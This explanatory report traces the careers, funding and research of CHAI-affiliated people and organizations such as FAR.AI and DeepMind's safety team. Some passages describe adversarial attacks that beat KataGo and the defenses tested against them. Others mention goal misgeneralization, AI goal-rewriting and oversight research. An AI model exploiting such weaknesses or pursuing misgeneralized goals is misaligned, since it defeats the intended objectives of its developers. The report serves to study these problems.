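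The dispute is partly about whether one company can reduce the danger by holding back. Shah and colleagues had already warned that one developer's restraint may achieve little. Earlier in 2026, CAIS's newsletter described the opposite problem, in which a developer that loosens its commitments to keep up speeds up AI development and gives other companies more reason to loosen theirs. Anthropic's strategy makes sense if its competitors copy its precautions, but it makes the race worse if they copy only its speed.

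CAIS is not neutral here, since in 2023 it was advising xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and an xAI co-founder signed the statement. But the charges concern Anthropic's public conduct, so readers can check them without trusting CAIS. Other safety researchers have been just as harsh. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

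The statement had no obvious effect on investors. Anthropic's offering went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion.

### Why start an organization

Gleave has explained why a graduate might want to start an organization instead of taking a job. The best-supported reason is the need for engineers. A large experiment may need several people to write software full time, but professors mostly work with students, who have to produce their own research. The 2022 announcement was almost entirely about this problem. A year later, in *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, Pour described FAR.AI's projects as needing too many resources for academia but not yet ready for commercial use.

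People who want to choose their own research subject might avoid companies for that reason, but it wouldn't be a reason to avoid universities. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan write in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that managers at AI companies often set the research agenda, so junior staff get little practice in developing their own ideas. But they praise the doctorate for its unusual freedom, and professors have at least as much.

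Gleave and colleagues warn that nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research often have a fixed agenda and fairly junior staff, who may not be good mentors. Founders therefore have more freedom than most of the people they hire. Gleave and colleagues think that an entrepreneurial researcher with a distinctive agenda is well placed to start a nonprofit.

The evidence that founders wanted to work faster is weaker. CAIS argued in 2023 that research and regulation both had to move quickly because nobody knew how soon advanced AI would arrive. FAR.AI now advertises "the velocity of a startup" in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, but that is a slogan for job applicants, and the 2022 announcement was much more about hiring than speed.

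The dates suggest that the available money mattered, though the announcement didn't give it as a reason either. Because Open Philanthropy was already paying, the fund could offer engineers for free before it had any customers. Most new graduates could not have done that with their own money. But funding was still limited. In December 2023, FAR.AI wanted to add up to five technical staff over the next year but had secured only enough money to be comfortable hiring one or two.

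By 2025 Gleave had another reason: a group that invents a safety method hopes that others will test it on large models, persuade companies to use it and explain it to governments, but often nobody does. FAR.AI tries to do all of these things itself.

### Chan, Filan, Gates and Gilbert

By January 2023, Chan was working at METR, then called ARC Evals. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Chan evaluated large language models there. He had previously worked at Redwood Research, where he studied how to examine models' internal workings and how to train models on inputs designed to make them fail.

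METR is financially healthier than many nonprofits. In 2024 it took in $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The $5.4 million surplus would have paid for about eight more months at the same rate of spending.

Filan is a research manager at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He helps the new researchers plan and finish their projects. His own research began before CHAI, with a 2016 project on whether an AI would rewrite its goals to make them easier to achieve. A cleaning robot, for example, could give itself the goal of doing nothing. Filan and his coauthors found that an AI won't do this if it foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goal. The robot would keep its goal of a clean house because changing it would leave the house dirty. CHAI's list of September 2026 is the latest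 dated record of Filan's job at MATS, but his biography there is old.

It is unclear whether Gates is still at FAR.AI. CHAI listed them as head of community in September 2026, but *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* did not include them among the leadership or operations staff in March. They were also missing from the shorter list of nine employees that FAR.AI showed in November, though that list leaves out most of the staff.

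All three people joined organizations with some tie to Gleave. FAR.AI's shared office was hosting MATS in 2023, and Gleave is on METR's board, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*. Such ties make it easier to find jobs and collaborators, but they also let a few people influence several organizations that outsiders might think are independent of each other.

CHAI lists Gilbert as chief executive of Hortus AI but doesn't say whether it is a company or a nonprofit. The title could fit either, since Gleave has the same one at a nonprofit. In earlier research, Gilbert argued for developing advanced AI democratically, so that it reflects the preferences of everyone with a stake in it.

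### Funders, managers and staff

Open Philanthropy funded several stages of Gleave's career. It paid for his doctoral fellowship, according to a biography published by the Foresight Institute. It was also a major funder of CHAI, where he trained, and it supported FAR.AI from the start. If it had lost interest in AI safety, the fellowship, CHAI and FAR.AI could all have run short of money at once.

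FAR.AI now has more funders and says this helps it survive changes in what donors want. But Gleave said in 2025 that some of its activities still fall outside its main donors' priorities, so it has to raise money for those separately. CAIS also asks the public for donations, including in its newsletter.

Taking money from companies would reduce this dependence but create a new one on the companies. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for companies and charges for-profit developers market rates where practical. Its policy limits this income to 10 percent of its revenue. The limit also covers money from charities acting on a company's behalf. The policy doesn't specify whether that includes the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

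The stronger objection is that FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't discuss what it finds in unreleased models, even though those findings might interest the public most. FAR.AI replies that it has turned down contracts restricting its right to publish non-confidential insights, and that it will never give up the right to comment on models that are already public. It will delay publication to let a developer fix a dangerous flaw, but not to protect a company from competition. These safeguards are reasonable, but outsiders have to trust FAR.AI to apply them.

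Gleave acknowledges that people find FAR.AI confusing because it does research, runs events and advises governments, and that groups with a narrower purpose can be more focused. But he argues that somebody has to take an idea all the way from a paper to a product. He has said he would welcome competitors, so that FAR.AI wouldn't have to do so many things, and that it could turn some of its activities into separate organizations.

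A founder who wants a larger team in order to do more research may also end up spending much of the time managing it. FAR.AI's 2023 research summary describes about a dozen projects and names Gleave as a researcher on only one. In 2025 he said a chief operating officer was probably the most important hire of the year. By November 2026 Boston Nyer had that job and Berzins had become president. Gleave still does some research on deceptive models, according to his FAR.AI profile.

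AI companies and nonprofits compete for the same people. Of FAR.AI's first four leaders, who announced the fund in 2022, Emmons went to Google DeepMind and Perez to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce the companies' advantage in money and computing power for at least one nonprofit, Resolution. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will receive $108 million, plus another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. The full $160 million would be more than five times what all of FAR.AI's funders committed in 2025, but Resolution hopes only to get closer to an even footing with the leading companies.

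## Affiliated professors who moved to companies, nonprofits or other universities

When CHAI opened in 2016, Russell's three co-investigators at Berkeley were Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Tom Griffiths. Griffiths has since moved to Princeton, Dragan runs AI safety at Google DeepMind, and Abbeel has a senior research job at Amazon.

A professor who takes a company job may resign, go on leave, or do both jobs at once. A professor on leave stops most university work but can return to the same post.

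| Professor | Move | University post | Latest position on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Google DeepMind, announced December 2023 | On leave from Berkeley | Director, AI Safety and Alignment, July 2026 |
| Pieter Abbeel | OpenAI, 2016–2017; Covariant, from 2017; Amazon, from August 2024 | Kept his Berkeley professorship | Head of frontier model research at Amazon, December 2025 |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | DeepMind, by 2021 | Still listed at Michigan | Researcher, 2021 |
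| Jacob Steinhardt | Transluce, launched October 2024 | Terms unclear | Chief executive, October 2024 |
| Tom Griffiths | Princeton, 2018 | Left Berkeley | Professor, September 2026 |
| Moritz Hardt | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, by 2022 | Left Berkeley | Director, 2022 |
| Rediet Abebe | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, undated | Terms unclear | Principal investigator, undated |

In September 2026, CHAI's list omitted most of the company jobs. It gave only academic posts for Dragan and Singh, and its entry for Abbeel included OpenAI but not Covariant or Amazon.

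### Dragan at Google DeepMind

In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) announced that she was taking leave from Berkeley, where she had been a professor for eight years, to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She said that AI was becoming more capable and that it was time for her to work on alignment in industry as well. Her former students Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac attended. She also used the talk to recruit, because DeepMind was expanding its safety staff in the San Francisco Bay Area.

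Anca Dragan's organization at DeepMind combined the company's existing safety teams with new ones, including a team for AGI. Its early tasks included stopping Gemini from giving bad medical advice and protecting children who use it. In *Anca Dragan*, an undated biography on Underline, she writes that she is responsible both for current Gemini models and for preparing for more capable ones, and that she is still a co-investigator at CHAI.

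In July 2026, FAR.AI's page on Anca Dragan still listed both her Google and Berkeley titles. That September, more than two and a half years after announcing her leave, she published the essay on reasoning transparency with Rohin Shah. Universities usually grant leave for a year or two, while a doctorate takes five or six, so a new student can't safely count on her return.

The leadership of her employer, DeepMind, changed in the meantime. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disagreed and said the lab would keep separate leadership and autonomy in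 research.

The article doesn't mention Dragan, and there is no sign that the change affected her teams. But a reorganization like this shows why leave is valuable to a professor. Dragan could return to Berkeley if Google lost interest in her work, while Alex Turner had no such post to return to when he resigned. The disadvantage for the university is that it can't permanently fill a position it is holding for someone.

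### Abbeel, Singh and Steinhardt

Abbeel has combined university and company work for most of CHAI's existence. After leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Covariant, which developed AI for warehouse robots. Two of the other founders, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, had been his doctoral students. In August 2024 Amazon hired all three, along with about a quarter of Covariant's staff, and bought a license to its robot models. In December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel in charge of research on its most advanced AI models, and he continued to work on robotics.

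Abbeel's move differs from Dragan's because his job is to make Amazon's models more capable. CHAI's entry for him lists AI safety last among his research interests, which are mostly in robotics and machine learning. His time at Covariant doesn't seem to have damaged his academic reputation. He received the 2021 ACM Prize in Computing, which Russell called the most prestigious mid-career award in computer science, although such prizes reward work from many years earlier.

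Singh, a reinforcement learning specialist at Michigan, was publishing as a DeepMind researcher by 2021. That year he and three colleagues argued in *Reward Is Enough* that maximizing a reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. CHAI was founded out of worry about machines that maximize a fixed reward, so Singh's place on its faculty doesn't mean he shares Russell's agenda. His absence would have affected students at Michigan much more than those at Berkeley.

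Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate, launched the nonprofit Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann in October 2024 to build open tools for understanding and overseeing AI systems. A student whose adviser runs a nonprofit has less reason to worry about trade secrets, but running any organization takes time away from supervision.

### Moves between universities

Griffiths left for Princeton in 2018, and CHAI still counts him among its core faculty. The only other core faculty member to leave Berkeley is the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. CHAI still lists her as a Berkeley professor, but her biography on the same page says she will join Princeton in July 2018. Hardt, known for research on fairness in machine learning, became a director at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, Germany. Abebe, who studies algorithms and inequality, also moved to Tübingen.

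Two assistant professors have arrived. Emma Pierson came from Cornell and planned to take doctoral students starting in fall 2025. She develops methods for studying inequality and health care with large datasets. Serina Chang, who has a Stanford doctorate, uses AI to study human behavior and public health. CHAI's biography of Chang still lists her at Microsoft Research, where she was a postdoc.

The core faculty has ten members, slightly more than in 2022, but five of them, including Griffiths and Lombrozo, have posts at other universities. Of the other five, Dragan is on leave and Abbeel works for Amazon. That leaves Russell, Pierson and Chang, and only Russell works mainly on keeping advanced AI under human control.

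Russell advises all but one of the students whose adviser CHAI names. Affiliates such as Nika Haghtalab share some of the supervision, but if Russell retired or took a long leave, most of the center's students would have no obvious replacement adviser on campus.

### What a departure does to a doctoral student

Dragan's best-known students had all finished before she went to Google. Fisac graduated in 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Shah in 2020, and Smitha Milli, whom she advised with Hardt, in 2022. NVIDIA's *Andrea Bajcsy* describes Bajcsy as a final-year student working with Dragan and Claire Tomlin, another Berkeley professor, and Bajcsy was at Carnegie Mellon by May 2023. Andreea Bobu finished in 2023 and became an assistant professor at MIT the next year. Their success is some evidence about Dragan as a full-time adviser, but it doesn't show how her students fare after she leaves.

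Micah Carroll, Cassidy Laidlaw and Jessy Lin had started their doctorates in 2019 or 2020 and were in their fourth or fifth year when Dragan announced her leave. Dragan and Russell advised Carroll and Laidlaw, while Dragan and Dan Klein, a Berkeley specialist in language processing, advised Lin. How their supervision changed is not public, so the likely effects can only be inferred from how a doctorate normally runs.

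Students first lose time with their adviser. Suppose a professor gives each of her eight students 90 minutes a week. If she cuts her university work to one eight-hour day a week and spends two hours of it on a group meeting and paperwork, each student gets 45 minutes. She can still hold a short meeting about results, but she will probably have to give up reading drafts closely or talking through half-formed ideas.

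Dragan planned to split her time between Google and her lab, but the company job is demanding. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time. That engineer wasn't running a safety organization or a university lab, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much time Dragan has left for her lab.

How much a professor's departure affects a student also depends on the student's year in the program. A fifth-year student usually has a topic and several papers and needs someone to read and sign the thesis, while a first-year student needs help finding a problem worth five years of work. Because a professor on leave has good reason to admit few or no new students, a departure may mostly harm people who never join the group.

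A second adviser on campus helps a great deal when the first one leaves. Griffiths left for Princeton about two years into Vael Gates's Berkeley doctorate. Gates stayed and finished in 2021, with Griffiths still named as adviser. Gates also worked with Dragan and Anant Sahai, another Berkeley professor, on how to combine the preferences of several people. They gave participants a problem in which agents wanted different things, and used the answers to model what people consider fair. A student in a smaller department might not have found two local professors interested in such a project.

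When a professor leaves, losing funding can be a more urgent problem for students than losing advice. Doctoral students in computer science are usually paid from a professor's research grants or for teaching. A federal grant names a principal investigator, and the university needs the agency's approval if that person leaves the project for more than three months or cuts their time on it by a quarter. If the agency doesn't accept a substitute, the student may have to teach more or move to another professor's project.

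CHAI's students have some protection against losing funding when a professor leaves. Russell reported in 2022 that the center's main support came from gifts by organizations and individuals. A center can usually move gift money between groups more easily than a grant for a specific project. But donors can stop giving, and one funder, Coefficient Giving, has provided a large part of CHAI's money.

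Students don't get access to a company's computing power just because their adviser takes a job there. A Google director, for example, can't simply let a Berkeley student experiment on an unreleased Gemini model. The student would normally need an internship or a formal agreement, and the company could then decide what the student may publish. This is a serious restriction for a thesis, which has to be public.

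Students probably get better introductions to employers when their professor joins a company. Dragan invited people in the Bay Area who wanted to work on alignment to contact her, and her own students already knew her. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's AGI safety team had advised more than 70 outside pieces of work in two years. This is about 35 a year, slightly more than the 32 papers by student researchers in Russell's 2023 report. Advising a paper can involve much less than supervising a doctorate, but a student without contacts at Google would have welcomed it.

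### Which subjects a student can take up

Dragan's 2023 talk contains a good example of a problem that suits a university. Developers who train AI on human feedback need a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. The usual model assumes that people generally choose the better option but make mistakes, especially when two options are close in value. If option A is worth *d* points more than option B, a person picks A with probability

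1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Suppose a navigation app offers a woman a safe route and a fast one, and she picks the safe one 73 percent of the time. Under the app's model of her choices, this means the safe route is worth 1 point more to her. But perhaps on 40 percent of her trips she taps whichever route appears first, and each route appears first equally often. Those trips contribute 20 of the 73 percentage points. She must then be choosing the safe route on about 88 percent of her other trips, which corresponds to a difference of 2 points. In that case, the app's estimate of how much she values safety is half what it should be, because its model ignores her habit of tapping the first route.

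Dragan said even a tiny error in the model of people, in just the wrong place, can have a catastrophic effect on what the AI learns. Her group had also found conditions under which a better model of people guarantees a better result. The main condition is that the probability of a person's behavior is "log-concave" in the values the AI is trying to learn. Roughly, the evidence has to point toward one best guess, not several that are far apart. Dragan thought real people probably don't quite meet this condition.

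A student can prove such a theorem without a large computer or access to Gemini. The theorem may take years to become useful, so the work is harder to justify at a company with a model to release.

Shah and Farquhar wrote that DeepMind's safety team used to avoid working on Gemini's existing problems, because this took a lot of effort and the problems seemed poor guides to future risks. The team now chooses projects that it can put into Gemini, because it thinks today's models are fairly similar to the ones that will speed up AI research. Most of its recent oversight work has tested forms of debate between AI systems, and it hadn't published that work by July 2026.

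An adviser who spends most of the week on such projects will probably start to find them more interesting than a theorem about log-concavity. The student may get a more realistic problem, or one that only Google can solve. A student who finds a serious flaw in Gemini would also have to decide whether to publish it while depending on a Google director for a reference.

The two jobs do overlap, however. Dragan's *What to optimize for*, a conference talk from July 2025, traces the question of which goal a machine should have from her doctorate on robot arms through her Berkeley lab to Gemini. A student who began with her on robots would still find her working on a familiar problem.

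### Research on departing professors

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, is the best-known study of what AI students lose when professors leave. It covers departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. An early version counted 153 professors who left completely for industry and 68 who kept a part-time university post. Gofman and Jin then compared AI startups founded by graduates of universities with more and fewer departures.

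Gofman and Jin found that students from universities that lost AI professors founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear when the professors who left had tenure, taught at top universities or specialized in deep learning, all of which are true of Abbeel. Gofman and Jin thought the most likely explanation was that students learned less about AI.

It is hard to be sure the departures caused the decline, because a university that is already getting weaker may lose both professors and its most ambitious students. Gofman and Jin looked for such problems in the university or its city and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the result.

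The bigger difficulty is applying the result to CHAI. Founding a startup is rare and a rather odd measure of a doctoral student's education, and few of the center's graduates have tried it. The study also includes students who took courses from a professor but never had a professor as an adviser. For them, a professor's departure means a worse course or none. A doctoral student whose adviser leaves could lose much more, but is also more likely to follow the adviser into a good job.

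Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning or were often cited. The influence of those who moved, measured by citations, rose at first and then declined the longer they stayed in industry.

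If Dragan follows that pattern, the public will see less of her research over time, even if Google uses more of it. Citations are a poor measure of a safety director's influence, because a safeguard she persuades Google to add to Gemini could matter more than a widely cited paper without ever being cited.

### The case for dual posts

Supporters of dual posts think students benefit from an adviser who knows what is happening inside a company. Dragan has said that her lab's research and DeepMind's are complementary. A professor who works on Gemini learns which safety problems developers have already solved and which ones seem important only to outsiders. Without that knowledge, students could spend years on a problem that has already been solved.

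Abbeel's record is the best evidence for this view at CHAI. Chen and Duan started a company with him. Thanard Kurutach and Olivia Watkins were his doctoral students while he was also at Covariant, and both finished and found jobs at AI companies. Watkins took about five years, which is quick for the center. But each had a second adviser, and a professor as prominent as Abbeel attracts students who would probably do well anywhere.

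The 2018 essay *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*, by professors Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, argued against arrangements in which a professor spends about 80 percent of their time at a company and 20 percent at the university. Recht and Efros teach at Berkeley, where their own colleagues faced the choice of whether to accept such arrangements.

The effect on students depends heavily on how much time their adviser spends at a company. The University of California lets most professors do up to 39 days of paid outside work in an academic year, or about one day a week. Dragan's biography mentions six years of consulting for Waymo, and during that time she trained most of the students who are now professors. Having an adviser in industry one day a week seems to have done them little harm and may well have helped. The first students to spend most of a doctorate with an adviser in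 industry four days a week don't yet have careers that can be compared with theirs.

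## Whether the center's research ideas moved with its graduates

A research center can influence other places through the people it trains and the ideas they take with them. But a graduate may drop the center's ideas after leaving, and a researcher in another country can adopt them from a published paper without ever visiting Berkeley.

The table compares what four CHAI graduates and Dan Hendrycks studied at Berkeley with what they published later. Hendrycks's doctoral research had little to do with the center's main model.

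| Graduate | Research at Berkeley | Later research | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Attacks on game-playing agents, comparing reward functions | Attacks on Go programs, and defenses | The method |
| Michael Dennis | Training environments that a program designs | Game worlds that a model generates | The subject |
| Rohin Shah | Inferring preferences, assistance games | Overseeing and monitoring large models | The general aim |
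| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistance games, AI as an employee with an incomplete contract | Human feedback, contracts, oversight, the insides of models | The question |
| Dan Hendrycks | Benchmarks, unfamiliar inputs | Benchmarks, public policy | The method |

All five kept something from their doctorates, but none now works mainly on assistance games. This is only weak evidence that they rejected the idea, because large language models changed many AI researchers' work during the same years.

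### Gleave's attacks on Go programs

Gleave's research is the easiest to follow. As a student he worked on ways to compare reward functions and trained programs to make other programs fail. Dennis and Russell were among his coauthors on a 2020 paper about simulated robots that play simple games against each other. According to CHAI, the attacking programs won while behaving seemingly at random. One simulated goalkeeper collapsed, and the kicker, which had never faced an opponent that did that, often failed to score.

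Those robots weren't especially good at their games, so a stronger player might have withstood such an attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Gleave was at FAR.AI by then, and Dennis and Russell were again coauthors.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's weights.

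The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing each move without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result and trained a second attacker against this patched version.

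The second attacker let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 95.7 percent of games. Even against an unpatched KataGo searching 10 million positions per move, it won 72 percent.

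The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it had found a specific weakness in KataGo. Expert players could learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. In his 2023 report, Russell used the result as an example of why it isn't enough for an AI system to seem to work.

FAR.AI then tested three defenses against the weakness and reported the results in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The researchers thought Go should be an easy case because the programs are far better than people and an attacker can make only legal moves. Beginners can also learn to avoid the ring trap.

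| Defense | Result against known attacks | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost up to 92% of games |
| Attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds | Lost only a few percent of games | Lost 81% of games to an attacker trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power |
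| A new Go program used a different type of neural network | Not trained on the attack | Also lost to ring attacks |

The defenses stopped the attacks that the researchers already knew about, and new attackers did worse when the defended program searched further ahead. But after the nine rounds, the last attacker still won 42 percent of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker beat a defended KataGo with an entirely different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

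Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that trains only against itself never faces an opponent that plays differently, so training may never expose its weakness.

The defense paper has five authors, four of whom had worked on the original attack. None of the five gave a Berkeley affiliation, so this line of research did leave the center with Gleave. However, it belongs to the center's work on the weaknesses of deep learning and doesn't use assistance games.

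### Dennis, Shah, Hadfield-Menell and Hendrycks

Dennis also continued his doctoral subject, but its connection to safety became weaker. In 2020 he and colleagues, including Russell, published a way for one program to design training environments for another. Suppose the designer builds mazes for a learner, and a second learner tries the same mazes. The designer's score is the second learner's score minus the first one's. If both learners score 0 because a maze is impossible, or both score 10 because it is easy, the designer scores 0. If the second learner scores 10 and the first scores 2, the designer scores 8. The designer therefore learns to build mazes that can be solved, but not yet by the first learner.

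Like the assistance game, the method deals with something that people can't fully specify by hand. In an assistance game this is the goal, and in Dennis's work it is the range of situations an agent should be ready for.

At Google DeepMind, Dennis co-authored the 2024 paper on Genie, a system that learned from videos of computer games and can turn a single picture into a playable world. Such worlds could give an agent far more varied practice than hand-built mazes. That practice might make the agent more reliable in unfamiliar places, but it would also make it more capable, which a company has good reasons to want whether or not it cares about safety.

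Shah changed his subject more. In a 2019 paper, he and colleagues pointed out that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before anyone switches on a robot there, so the room is evidence of what they want. Suppose a vase stands unbroken on the shortest route to a woman's kitchen, and that it had a 90 percent chance of surviving this long if she cares about it and a 10 percent chance if she doesn't. A robot that started with even odds that she cares should now put the probability at 90 percent and go around the vase, even though nobody has mentioned the vase to it.

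Shah also did some of the basic theory of assistance games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues credit him and his coauthors with showing in 2020 that a machine playing such a game can satisfy people's preferences better than one that uses ordinary reward learning. *AssistanceZero* relies on another of their results, which is that a fixed model of the person's behavior turns the two-player game into a planning problem for the machine alone.

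Shah's work at DeepMind started from a different account of what can go wrong than Russell's King Midas problem, in which people give a machine the wrong objective. In 2022 Shah and colleagues described systems that learn the wrong goal even though the developers rewarded the right behavior. One agent trained with a partner that always visited colored spheres in the correct order. It learned to follow the partner, and kept following when a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which emphasizes oversight and monitoring, is designed for this kind of failure as well as for badly chosen objectives.

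Hadfield-Menell still works on the question from his doctorate, but with a wider range of methods. His thesis was about what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) but can't write a contract that covers every situation. A human worker can often fill the gaps with common sense, which a robot might lack.

At MIT, Hadfield-Menell's group continues this economic approach in its research on contracts between AI agents and on institutions to oversee AI, and its research on human feedback continues his work on reward learning. Its studies of how language models work internally and of tampering attacks have much less to do with the thesis. He also kept working with the center after the move. Russell lists a 2022 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and the student Micah Carroll on recommender systems that change what their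 users want.

Hendrycks made MMLU as a student and helped develop further tests at the Center for AI Safety, so his research moved with him at least as clearly as Gleave's did. But that continuity alone doesn't demonstrate CHAI's intellectual influence. MMLU measures what a model knows and doesn't involve a person whose goal the machine has to discover. Hendrycks's advisers were Dawn Song, a Berkeley security researcher, and Jacob Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate. Counting MMLU as a CHAI idea would mean crediting CHAI with anything that someone on its roster invented.

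### Who works on assistance games now

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of who still develops the center's main model. Their authors come from three groups, though four papers are too few to measure the size of the field.

| Paper | Authors' institutions | Tie to CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| *AssistanceZero*, April 2025 | Berkeley | Current students and faculty |
| *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, July 2026 | Berkeley | Current faculty and a student |
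| *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, July 2026 | Princeton | A graduate, Jaime Fernández Fisac, and Elle Lazarski |
| *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents*, September 2026 | National University of Singapore, Oxford, a Singapore research agency | Outsiders |

None of the four papers lists a company as an author's affiliation. Dragan, a coauthor of *AssistanceZero*, listed her Berkeley affiliation, although she was already working at Google.

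*AssistanceZero* tests an AI assistant that helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The experiment had more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant lost a point for each wrong block. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained their assistant to predict the house and the player's next action, and then to plan using those predictions.

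They first tested it with a simulated player, who needed about 245 actions to build a house alone. With the new assistant, the player needed 179, and the assistant built 26 percent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved the player only about four actions.

The researchers then recruited real people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

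The experiment shows that assistance games can work on a much larger problem than before. The researchers didn't test full RLHF, the training with human ratings that companies use for chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show whether assistance games work better. They thought people would struggle to judge single moves in Minecraft, such as whether a step left was more useful than a step up.

Fisac's paper with Lazarski is the best evidence that a graduate took the assistance game itself to another university. It continues the work he did at Berkeley with Vael Gates and Hadfield-Menell on people who deliberately teach a robot. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which.

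Suppose she wants shape A, but the robot thinks there is only a 25 percent chance of that. Placing a block at the side is the only sensible next move for A but one of two sensible moves for B. If she places one there and the robot assumes she is acting as if she were alone, it doubles the odds of A from 1:3 to 2:3. That puts the chance of A at only 40 percent, so the robot finishes B, and she can't do anything to stop it.

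A robot that expects her to be teaching it will reason instead that if she had wanted B, she would have chosen the move that signals only B, or at least avoided the one that suggests A. So it takes the side block to mean A. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that for a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives the best possible pair of strategies. Many real tasks won't belong to that class, and a person who isn't trying to teach may still confuse the robot.

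At Berkeley, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a person and a machine that play an assistance game repeatedly while the person's goal changes. They gave the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the two players earn at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a per-round loss that shrinks toward zero. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. This is the kind of proof Russell founded the center to produce, but a 63 percent guarantee is modest, and the person has to follow a prescribed learning method.

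The paper from Singapore and Oxford is evidence that the idea can spread without a graduate's involvement. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) used an assistance game to decide when a language model should ask a question and when it should act. They cite Hadfield-Menell's 2016 paper and *AssistanceZero*, which had suggested applying assistance games to language models.

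Suppose an assistant is 70 percent sure which of two restaurants a man wants it to book. The right booking is worth 10 points to him and the wrong one nothing, so booking at once is worth 7 points on average. If asking tells the assistant which one he wants but takes away 2 points for the trouble of answering, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and the assistant should ask. But if he can have a wrong booking corrected and lose only the same 2 points, booking at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The assistant should then book without asking, because he will probably have nothing to correct.

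On a test of household tasks, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent while asking about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when set to reason for longer. Language models simulated the users, and real people might answer less clearly.

The assistance game also has critics. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the machine is uncertain about a person's goals but assumes they are consistent. Someone who wants both to save money and to take an expensive holiday may have no settled preference for the machine to discover. Russell noted in 2022 that CHAI researchers have studied people who are unsure of their own preferences. That problem is easier, because those people may still have settled preferences to discover.

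### Credit for learning from human feedback

RLHF has influenced almost every major chatbot, but most of the direct credit for it belongs to people outside CHAI. Patel (2026) says in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano invented RLHF while he led alignment research at OpenAI. In a 2017 paper, Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. They trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions to reward the robot. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip.

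"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" had no authors from CHAI. Its authors included Dario Amodei, Shane Legg and Paul Christiano, who had been a doctoral student at Berkeley, but in theoretical computer science. Pieter Abbeel of CHAI was working at OpenAI around that time, so ideas could easily have passed between the two, but he wasn't an author, and contact alone doesn't show that CHAI contributed to the method.

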